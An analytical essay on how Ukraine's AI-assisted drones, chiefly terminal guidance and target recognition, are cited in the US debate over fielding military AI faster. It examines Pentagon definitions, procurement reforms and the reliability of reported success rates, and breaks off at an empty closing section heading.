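# Ukraine's battlefield drone autonomy as evidence in the US debate over the speed of military AI

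## Drone autonomy in Ukraine and the American dispute over speed

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine and Russia have come to fight much of their war with small, cheap drones. Since 2023, both have equipped some of them with software that can fly the end of an attack without a pilot. In the United States, those drones have become evidence in a dispute over how fast the Pentagon should field weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of faster fielding say Ukraine has proved that such weapons work and that a military can get them to its soldiers quickly. One of them, former Google head Eric Schmidt, argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He also founded Perennial Autonomy, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts among the key companies bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. Sceptics answer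 that the software does a narrow job unreliably, and that a country fighting for survival takes risks the United States does not need to take.

The Pentagon is already reorganising to move faster. In September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to deal with a buying system that lags behind the technology.

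Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "autonomous". In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, former Ukrainian government adviser Kateryna Bondar notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of the word and that Ukrainian sources often use it for anything unmanned. This makes it easy to mistake a fact about drones for a fact about AI. For example, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure covers all drones, including those that a human steers all the way to the target.

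### Why jamming made autonomy attractive

The typical attack drone of this war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through its live camera view. At the May 2025 event on which CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) is based, Bondar put the average price at $200 to $1,000 and the usual range at 5 to 15 kilometres. The ordinary version depends on a radio link that carries pictures to the pilot and commands back to the drone. The main defence against piloted drones is electronic warfare, which means jamming or faking radio and satellite-navigation signals. A jammer attacks the radio link by broadcasting at high power on the frequencies the drone uses. Once the noise drowns out the pilot's signal, nobody is steering the drone and it usually crashes.

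According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers to protect a single valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and larger generator-powered equipment to cover much wider areas. The short range of the portable jammers made terminal guidance attractive. This software keeps a drone flying at a target its pilot has chosen, even if the radio link is lost in the last stretch. If the pilot can pick the target from outside the portable jammer's range and the drone can finish the flight alone, the jammer loses most of its value.

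The same software also helps when the enemy is not jamming. Hills and buildings block a low-flying drone's signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

Terminal guidance cannot help a drone if wide-area jamming keeps it from getting within sight of a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones after launch. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war daily, reports the complaint in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

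### One attack from launch to impact

CSIS describes two widely used Ukrainian guidance systems that work in much the same way. A typical attack with either runs as follows.

A pilot launches the drone and steers it by hand towards the area where he expects to find something. If the drone crosses a jammed area on the way, one of the two systems lets the pilot set it to hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side. This resembles cruise control in a car more than navigation, because the drone flies straight ahead without working out anything about its surroundings.

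Over the target area, the pilot searches the camera image by eye unless the drone has software to help. Some drones carry automatic target recognition, which finds and classifies possible targets and marks them on the pilot's screen. At this stage the software only makes suggestions. *Found It, Struck It*, Martyshchenko's Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic user who says the AI detects a target a kilometre away and puts a box around it when the human may not have seen it at all.

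The pilot then judges what the object is and whether to attack it, and confirms the choice with a switch. From there the software flies the drone. One part follows the target from frame to frame while another works the controls. The drone is usually between 100 and 1,000 metres from the target when the software takes over, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

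The pilot can still adjust the drone's aim to a better point on the target as long as the radio link survives. If jamming cuts the link, the drone follows its last instruction, and nobody can call off the attack. The weapon then operates without human control for a few seconds, though it is carrying out a decision that a person has just made.

The drone strikes within what Ukrainian operators call a reasonable radius. It will probably hit a tank, though perhaps not where the armour is thin, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. The engagement success rates that advocates quote measure how many drones reach a target, not how many targets are destroyed.

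### Four functions under one word

Terminal guidance is the simplest of the functions that people call autonomy. A human has already selected the target, and the software only has to keep tracking it, without identifying what it is. Automatic target recognition has to detect an object, classify it and then track it, even in fog or at night, and against an enemy who sets out inflatable tanks and camouflages real ones. Developers have to keep retraining it on new footage as the enemy changes its methods of deception.

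Navigation without GPS is a separate problem and matters most for the long-range drones that Ukraine sends into Russia, which must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres deep along the border. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data. CSIS found that the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route this way, but its final approach is mainly manual. On an FPV drone with terminal guidance, a human flies the route and software flies the final approach. CSIS classes both as "autonomous navigation", so a success rate quoted under that term may describe the last few hundred metres of an FPV flight.

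At the time of the CSIS report, Ukraine had tried swarming, in which several drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves, only in small experiments. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind, but it was not a swarm, because people steered the machines remotely throughout.

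The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance modules are in serial production, has a five-stage plan for full autonomy, starting with terminal guidance. In the later stages, the drone would drop a bomb and return, then recognise targets, navigate without GPS, and take off and land on its own. Eventually the pilot would only need to launch it and mark a point on a map.

### The Pentagon's definitions

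American policy classifies these weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the categories and replaced a 2012 version. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

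The usual Ukrainian system is clearly semi-autonomous. The directive expressly lets a semi-autonomous weapon use terminal guidance to home in on selected targets. It also allows software to find, identify and point out possible targets, as long as the operator decides whether to engage. A drone that loses its radio link can still be semi-autonomous, because the directive puts "fire and forget" missiles in the same class. US policy therefore already permits most of what Ukraine's AI-guided drones do, without the senior review that most autonomous weapons must pass.

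The directive's definition is harder to apply when the operator selects a group. The directive accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group but rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. A drone sent to hunt for any tank within a marked zone would be an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a summer 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a case in between. A brigade launches drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

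Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, came close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones' software could identify and prioritise targets and keep them flying after they lost the signal. That still looks semi-autonomous, if only because humans made the final selection. The directive's wording allows for this because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to engage, and a military can switch off a drone's ability to choose targets before fielding it.

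These definitions may change, because in a 2026 memorandum the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. No revised text appears to have been published by early December.

### Adoption on both sides

In 2022 the drones on both sides depended on human pilots. The push for machine vision, which lets a drone store a target's image and keep tracking it, began around mid-2023. Russia moved first, with the Lancet-3, a drone that can circle before it dives. That autumn both countries boasted of drones that tracked targets with AI, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout. Breaking Defense reported that by early 2024 analysts had concluded that neither side had made the technology work well enough for war, and Russia seems to have dropped the feature from the Lancet for a time. Ukrainian forces showed machine-vision drones in March 2024, and reports of AI-guided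 drones at the front picked up again that autumn.

The firmest number for Ukraine is from 2024, when its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, roughly 0.5 percent of the country's total output of nearly 2 million. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true total might be much higher, because the 10,000 includes only drones that definitely had AI guidance. Her earlier CSIS report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, found that most military AI there was experimental and played a supporting role.

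She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. This has become the best-known figure about Ukrainian plans, but it is only one well-connected researcher's estimate, and Kyiv had published no such target. Reaching half would have meant going from 10,000 such drones to about a million in a year.

The evidence on Russian drone autonomy is patchier and comes largely from Ukrainian sources. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has already chosen. The same month a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a group of six drones with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in test groups of two to six, and the drones were said to pick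 their own targets and strike without an operator's approval. This may be the same aircraft as the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and which Just Security dates to February 2025. If the descriptions are right, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. But the claim that it chooses its own targets rests mostly on Ukrainian accounts, and wreckage is better evidence of what a drone carries than of who chose its last target.

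Ukraine has made similar claims. In late May 2025 Fedorov announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War said that both the Russian and Ukrainian systems were still being tested and that their degree of autonomy was unclear. It concluded on 2 June 2025 that neither country had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale.

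Later counts cover drones in general. Russia produced up to 2 million small tactical drones in 2025 and put AI into some of its drones, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command citing the Institute. The number of Russian drones with AI is unknown.

### The cable, and the 2025 aim

The AI numbers stayed small partly because both armies found an easier way around jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. Pictures and commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot gets a better picture than radio provides. The drone has to carry the spool, however, so it can lift less explosive. Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of 40 or 50 kilometres. Bondar said at the CSIS event that AI is hard and takes a lot of resources, and that attaching a drone to a cable is much simpler.

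She presented the cable as a Ukrainian solution. The Institute for the Study of War gives more of the credit to Russia, whose developers worked on fibre-optic drones alongside machine vision so they wouldn't have to wait for the software to mature. From mid-2024 Russia's fibre-optic drones were hitting armoured vehicles that Ukrainian jammers could no longer protect, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to match Russian production. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

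That figure bears on whether Ukraine reached the supposed 50 percent in 2025. Ukraine very probably did not, though there seems to be no public count that would settle the question. Five months into the year the Institute saw no use at scale. In June 2026 the Reuters report *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) still described the drones as "mostly flown by pilots". That phrase is weak evidence by itself, since a pilot also flies a drone with terminal guidance for most of its route. The cables are stronger evidence, although the National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces and a cabled drone can carry guidance software too. A force with plenty of drones that could withstand jamming on their own would have had little reason to put most of its fleet on cables.

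Drone autonomy has increased since then, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported in October that both sides were using AI-powered drones and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason for it to want autonomy. Cabled drones don't solve this problem, because each one needs a skilled pilot at the controls until impact. CSIS found that troops could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas ordinary FPV flying takes extensive practice. The officers and officials whom Bondar interviewed spoke of getting their people out of direct combat altogether, which would require software that does much more than fly the last few hundred metres.

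## The case for faster fielding

The argument Americans draw from Ukraine is as much about buying weapons as about software. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under Michael Bloomberg, complained in *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Pentagon, once the world leader in military unmanned systems, had lost ground to other nations. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations have accepted a similar diagnosis.

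Advocates of faster fielding disagree about how to achieve it, and they cite Ukraine in support of four different proposals: buying cheap drones in bulk, removing the rules that slow fielding, letting front-line units do the buying, and getting much better at testing AI. The proposal to remove rules most directly threatens the review of AI weapons, and its supporters often rely on evidence for the other three.

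### Cheap drones in bulk

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defence under Biden, launched Replicator in August 2023 to counter China. She wanted the Pentagon to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose in large numbers) within 18 to 24 months. In a follow-up speech that September, which the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) summarises, she argued that China's advantage is mass (more ships, missiles and forces) and that large numbers of small machines could offset it. They can help a defender stop a bigger attacker while putting fewer people in the line of fire, and the military can upgrade them quickly.

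She cited Ukraine as evidence that this works. "We've seen in Ukraine what low-cost, attritable systems can do," she said, according to a report on the initiative by The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site.

Hicks thought the Pentagon was slow because good prototypes never reached mass production. She did not blame the review of AI weapons. She believed attention from senior leaders could get some prototypes into production with the funds and powers the Pentagon already had. She asked for no new money in the 2024 fiscal year and said she was not creating a new bureaucracy. She promised "safe and reliable" capabilities at speed, and in London in December 2024 she described Replicator as a way to "speed the scaling of responsible autonomy". The Department of Defense's summary of that speech, *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024), quotes her calling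 the war in Ukraine "a window into how future wars will be waged" but does not mention China.

Her case for accepting more risk was narrow. A commander can risk an attritable drone because losing it costs little. The risk that a drone attacks the wrong people does not fall as drones get cheaper, and may rise as the military buys more of them.

Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at George Mason University, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown the technology was ready and that bureaucracy was the main threat to Hicks's deadline. He added that drones that chose their own targets would need extra review under Directive 3000.09 and would arrive later. But he also pointed out that Ukraine, which is not subject to the American directive, had acknowledged it could field such weapons and had chosen not to. He suspected that the Ukrainians did not trust machine vision to identify targets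 correctly.

Kallenborn calculated that 2,000 drones at $20,000 each would cost $40 million, a tiny fraction of the Pentagon's budget. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought the hard part was making such drones useful in the Pacific. They would have to cover long distances, cope with rough seas and get through layered Chinese defences while staying cheap. An FPV drone with a range of 15 kilometres can't do this. Hicks could take from Ukraine the idea that large numbers of cheap drones matter, but not much of the hardware.

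### Caution as the main danger

On 10 July 2025 Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo in which he wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries were building millions of cheap ones. He did not mention China by name. He blamed American units' lack of such drones on the previous administration, which he said had "deployed red tape", and argued that the technology was advancing so fast that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". He rescinded policies that he said had hindered production, moved the authority to buy and operate drones towards the troops, and told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion".

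Like Fedorov's 95 percent, the casualty figure covers drones of every kind, so it supports buying drones but not trusting their software. Hegseth also treated several kinds of risk as one when he complained of timidity about everything "from budgeting to weaponizing and training". Someone can agree that the Pentagon should risk wasting money and crashing drones in exercises, but not that it should risk killing the wrong people.

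Six months later, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI. In the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told officials that "speed wins". He described military AI as a race and wrote that they must therefore accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He gave no evidence about the size of either risk and did not mention Ukraine or China.

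Launching the strategy at a SpaceX factory in Texas, Hegseth contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026). He wanted soldiers to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Where jammers and drones keep changing in response to each other, a weapon that passes a long test may have been tested only against last year's jamming. Waiting for certainty can then produce a less reliable weapon, and the delay harms soldiers who go without it in the meantime.

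How much testing he wanted to give up is less clear. He told officials to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and contracting, among other things. That could mean removing whatever slows testing, or removing tests that slow fielding. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called such barriers "operational risks", which could also be read either way.

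He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy and not a law, so the board's authority could in principle reach it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. (NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's revision, followed on 5 June 2026, the date that CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives.)

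In earlier Pentagon policy, "Responsible AI" meant testing, review and human judgment. In the strategy, Hegseth used the phrase to object to ideological "tuning" of AI models and to suppliers who restrict the military's lawful use of them. He then told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, so it is unclear how many of the older requirements survive.

### A command built to adapt

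Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he told troops at Quantico, Virginia. He said the lesson was that a military needs a system designed to adapt. This is a more careful reading of the war than the one in his July 2025 memo, because it credits Ukraine's way of working rather than any particular machine. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to link buying to operations, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs revise the equipment together. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy.

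The plan has grown quickly. In April Hegseth was still promising a smaller "sub-unified" command. The Pentagon was also asking for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. The group had previously received roughly $226 million. In June the Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a single manager for unmanned systems. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services was due to set up a component of the new command by mid-October.

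Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, is led by Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In October they published an open letter warning that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They also said they would judge success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that the military can scale up, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That measure gives officials no particular reason to look for imprecision.

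In early December the command was still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public the deadlines that West and Strasiser had set on 30 November. They were to give the forces guidance by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month, and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

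DefenseScoop reported that a proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command included special authority over test and evaluation. If the new command gets the same authority over the AI weapons it buys, the people under pressure to field a drone quickly could also decide whether it is ready.

### Letting the front line buy

CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which shares its title with Hegseth's July memo, is the fullest account of how Ukraine bought drones so fast. It draws on more than 50 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers and with Americans in the military and industry. Early in the war, even a basic purchase could take a year or two through Ukraine's ordinary buying process. The army could not officially buy FPV drones at all, because the military's catalogue had no name for them.

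In 2023 Ukraine's government created a separate budget for commercial drones, with its own rules, and gave it to a state communications agency. Private companies now pay for early development and bring the military a working prototype. The defence ministry tests the prototype and adds it to an approved list if it passes. Almost 700 front-line units can then buy from that list with their own funds. By 2025 nearly a third of the state's spending on weapons went to the commercial sector. Units in the US military, by contrast, receive budgets for pay, operations and maintenance but not for buying weapons.

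CSIS concludes that the United States needs options for "radical decentralization". Most of what it describes would not change American rules on AI weapons, since a brigade can buy drones from an approved list however strict the approval is. One of its findings does concern review. The Ukrainian government removed procedures, decision points and oversight that it considered unnecessary, though the ministry still tests drones before units can buy them. Ukraine also changed its budget, its buyers and its oversight at about the same time, during a war, so it is impossible to tell how much of the speed came from lighter oversight. CSIS calls the case "not conclusive" and says it is not a one-to-one template.

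Ruzic (2026) makes a bolder argument about Ukraine, Russia and China in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College. Ruzic argues that Western militaries judge weapons by accuracy and reliability under controlled conditions, and would do better to judge them by what each result costs and how quickly they can be improved once the enemy responds. On this view, the American problem is institutional rather than technological. Sanctions and battlefield losses forced Russia to judge weapons this way, and China could choose to do so.

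Ruzic's main evidence is Russia's Lancet attack drone. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, often against equipment worth millions, with drones that cost $30,000 to $35,000 each. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit their targets. These figures do not show how much autonomy contributed, because they do not separate strikes that software finished from strikes that a pilot flew to the end. Some of the strikes probably date from the period when Russia seems to have dropped the Lancet's automatic tracking. Open-source trackers also depend on footage that somebody chose to publish, which probably favours hits. One strike that Ruzic describes, from January 2026, is good evidence for pairing cheap attack drones with good scouting, because a separate reconnaissance drone sent back the coordinates of a German-made anti-aircraft gun before the Lancet attacked it.

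Ruzic's cost argument would also be just as strong if humans flew every drone. A $30 million Reaper, the large American drone, that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target. A $30,000 drone that destroys one target costs a tenth of that. The example assumes that the cheap drone never misses, but it would have to fail nine times in ten to cost as much per target as the Reaper. The comparison leaves out the Reaper's crews and missiles, and the reconnaissance that finds targets for the cheap drone, but it still makes a respectable case for cheap weapons.

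Ruzic proposes five reforms, all of which the Pentagon could supposedly make under its existing powers:

- Test American systems in combat with allies such as Ukraine, under ethics boards that decide within 72 hours instead of six months.
- Report the cost of each battlefield effect alongside the usual measures of capability.
- Make rapid buying programmes such as Replicator permanent, with development cycles of at most 12 months.
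- Set aside 1 to 2 percent of major programme budgets for research on problems that combat has revealed.
- Pay contractors for confirmed results in the field and not for meeting a specification.

The 72-hour boards are the proposal most directly related to review, but Ruzic does not explain how a board would do in three days what now takes six months. Ruzic writes that Ukraine's wartime system depends on an existential threat that makes people tolerate risks and loose regulation, and is therefore "not transferable as a peacetime model". American forces could still borrow parts of it, such as placing engineers alongside combat units.

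### Eric Schmidt's two roles

Schmidt, who sees a revolution in warfare in Ukraine, also has a business there. The Insider names his company, Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat), and the data company Palantir among the firms using the country as a testing ground. Schmidt also funded the Bumblebee, a drone with AI terminal guidance that Ukrainian forces had begun using by early 2025. Ruzic reports more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring, though this figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

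In Washington, his case relies on the threat from China. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded, proposed a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps in September 2025. According to Waterman's *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (2025), its leaders argued that sensors, AI and autonomy would decide whether the United States could offset the greater numbers of China and other potential adversaries. Hicks had similarly used Ukraine as the demonstration and China as the reason to hurry.

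Schmidt's stake probably gives him a closer view of how these drones perform than most commentators have. But his company stands to gain if the Pentagon accepts his account of the war, so his claims cannot replace independent results. Other suppliers are also close to the debate. At Quantico, Hegseth also named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, as co-directors of a project on the future of warfare.

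### Testing as the way to go faster

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, and Jane Pinelis, an AI engineer at Johns Hopkins University, also think the United States is too slow, and they want more testing capacity. *How the West Can Match Russia in Drone Innovation* (Bendett and Pinelis 2024) covers Ukraine but focuses on Russia, and it does not mention China. Bendett and Pinelis argue that Westerners have praised Ukrainian ingenuity and overlooked how effective Russia's "more reckless" approach has been. Russian volunteer groups were putting commercial AI software on attack drones and testing them in combat. One group claimed up to 90 percent accuracy for a small FPV drone. Bendett and Pinelis warn that such claims are hard to corroborate, but they expect the approach to spread.

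Some advocates of faster fielding argue that the Pentagon is limited most by its inability to assure AI systems, meaning to produce enough evidence that a system works as intended to satisfy the people who must approve it. It lacks the test sites, methods, money and staff to do so. If a war comes before it fixes this, it will have to choose between sending soldiers AI that nobody has properly tested and sending them none. These advocates want the Pentagon to spend heavily on assurance now to avoid that choice.

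They overstate one obstacle when they write that Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before development and before fielding. The directive requires testing for both, but semi-autonomous weapons, including the typical Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance, do not need the senior review.

Bendett and Pinelis agree with Hegseth that testing delays AI weapons. If approval takes months because the Pentagon has too few testers, it can hire more or skip the tests. Skipping them is quicker and cheaper, but then commanders find out how often the drone fails by using it. Hegseth's supporters can reply that there is no time to build what Bendett and Pinelis want. Nearly three years ago, the two estimated that it would take three to five years and conceded that the strategy would have to change if the need came sooner.

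### From Ukraine to lighter rules

The Pentagon could buy thousands of cheap drones, let brigades choose them and hire more testers without relaxing any rules on AI weapons. An advocate who uses Ukraine's experience to argue for lighter American rules needs four premises.

1. **The autonomy works.** Drones that finish the attack on their own must do better in combat than drones that people fly all the way. Otherwise faster fielding gives soldiers a worse weapon sooner. Casualty figures for all drones, Lancet hit rates and counts of Bumblebee flights cannot establish this.

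2. **Light review made Ukraine fast.** Ukraine also had a separate drone budget, hundreds of units with money to spend, companies that paid for their own prototypes, and an invading army. If those things account for most of its speed, the United States could cut its reviews and stay slow.

3. **Review rules are what slows the United States.** Ruzic puts the typical defence programme at five to ten years from concept to deployment. That figure covers defence programmes in general, so rules specific to AI weapons cannot explain most of it. The premise is more plausible for weapons that select their own targets, where Kallenborn expected Directive 3000.09 to add time.

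4. **The risks are comparable.** A rule can cause real delay and still be worth having. Ukraine may lose territory and soldiers while it waits for a better-tested drone, and that can justify accepting a drone that sometimes hits the wrong thing. A country at peace needs a separate argument that delay is as dangerous for it. In his AI strategy Hegseth told officials to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which asks them to assume this premise before anyone has shown it to be true.

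## How well the autonomy works in combat

The figures that Americans quote most often in support of the first premise come from the CSIS report of March 2025, in which Bondar put the engagement success rate at about 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and about 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. With autonomous navigation, a unit can often do with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine. Breaking Defense reported this on the day of publication as a "three- or four-fold" rise in the odds of hitting Russian targets. Steckler (2026) still cited the success rates 17 months later in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

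### What the 70 to 80 percent measures

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the success rates were correct. CSIS offers no other support, such as a log of flights. Their agreement is some evidence, because many of them watch the drones fly. But some sell guidance modules, and the interviewees may have picked up the same numbers from one another.

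The drop from eight or nine drones to one or two mostly restates the claimed rise in success rate, so it adds little independent evidence. At a 12 percent success rate, each success takes about eight attempts on average, and at 75 percent it takes 1.3.

The size of the gain from guidance depends on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. "Three to four times" is right only if drones without guidance succeed about 20 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the CSIS report, Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions with cheap FPV drones and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent with guidance is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a highly skilled pilot. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. His starting range matches the CSIS range for highly skilled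 pilots, so the two reported gains may differ more because of the baseline chosen than because of how well the software performed.

CSIS also does not say which launches the rate includes. If the count starts when the software locks on to a target, it excludes drones lost before that point. If units save their guided drones for clear days and tanks in open fields, the easy missions raise the rate. CSIS lists fog, snow, darkness and dense cities among the conditions that interfere with target recognition, but gives no separate success rates for them. The rate counts any drone that reaches its target, even if it doesn't destroy it.

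### What a guidance module is worth

The software is cheap enough that it could be worth buying even if the estimate of its success rate is badly wrong. In an invented example with realistic prices, a $500 drone that succeeds 15 percent of the time needs an average of 6.7 launches per success, which cost about $3,330. A $300 guidance module raises the price of each drone to $800, but if the guided drone succeeds 75 percent of the time, it needs an average of 1.3 launches per success, which cost about $1,070.

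The module pays for itself if the guided drone succeeds more than 24 percent of the time, since $800 divided by 0.24 is also about $3,330. The true rate could therefore be less than a third of what CSIS reports and the module would still be worth buying.

The calculation is much more sensitive to the pilot. Steckler gives a price of $300 for The Fourth Law's module, while CSIS had earlier put it at $50 to $100. The table shows how often a guided drone must succeed for the module to pay for itself at either price.

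| Success rate without guidance | Cost per success without guidance | Break-even rate, $300 module | Break-even rate, $100 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $3,330 | 24% | 18% |
| 30% | $1,670 | 48% | 36% |
| 50% | $1,000 | 80% | 60% |

On these numbers, a $300 module barely pays for itself with the best pilots but easily does with beginners, and an army that is expanding fast has many beginners. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective. The example also leaves out the pilot's time and the danger of launching six or seven drones from a position the enemy is looking for, both of which favour guidance.

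### A pilot's own count

Few people have published their own records of how often piloted drones succeed. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, did so in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone reached the intended target, the team identified it correctly, and the warhead exploded on impact. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that the team turned down in advance because of weather, faults or jamming. The team could truthfully report either rate, so it matters that CSIS does not say what it counted.

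Jajcay's standard is also stricter than CSIS's, because it excludes another 10 percent or so of sorties in which the drone hit the target but the warhead failed to explode. If reaching the target counts as success, his team succeeded in about 53 percent of sorties, far above CSIS's baseline of 10 to 20 percent. This is one team in one sector, but it suggests that the baseline varies a great deal between units.

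He came away disillusioned and would probably advise NATO armies not to buy FPV drones, but his figures can also support the case for autonomy. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of his team's sorties, more than any other cause he lists. If software had saved all those drones and their warheads had all worked, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. That is the upper limit, because terminal guidance can't rescue a drone that loses its signal before the pilot has found a target. Pilots also lost the video feed as their drones descended behind hills and buildings. Some would climb, point the drone at the target and hope momentum carried it there. Terminal guidance is a much better way to get the drone to its target.

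Other failures had nothing to do with steering. A quarter of the drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Few had night cameras, though Ukraine has 14 hours of darkness a day in winter. Friendly jamming caused about 3 percent of sorties to fail, and signals from other drones caused at least another 3 percent. As many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies, and a team could wait half an hour for one. A drone with terminal guidance still needs a frequency for most of its flight.

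The vast majority of sorties by Jajcay's team went after targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. Fewer than 10 percent of missions achieved a precision strike that no other weapon could have made. A sortie cost about $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100. Better guidance would have helped the team hit more targets, but many of those targets would already have been damaged.

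### Where the software falls short

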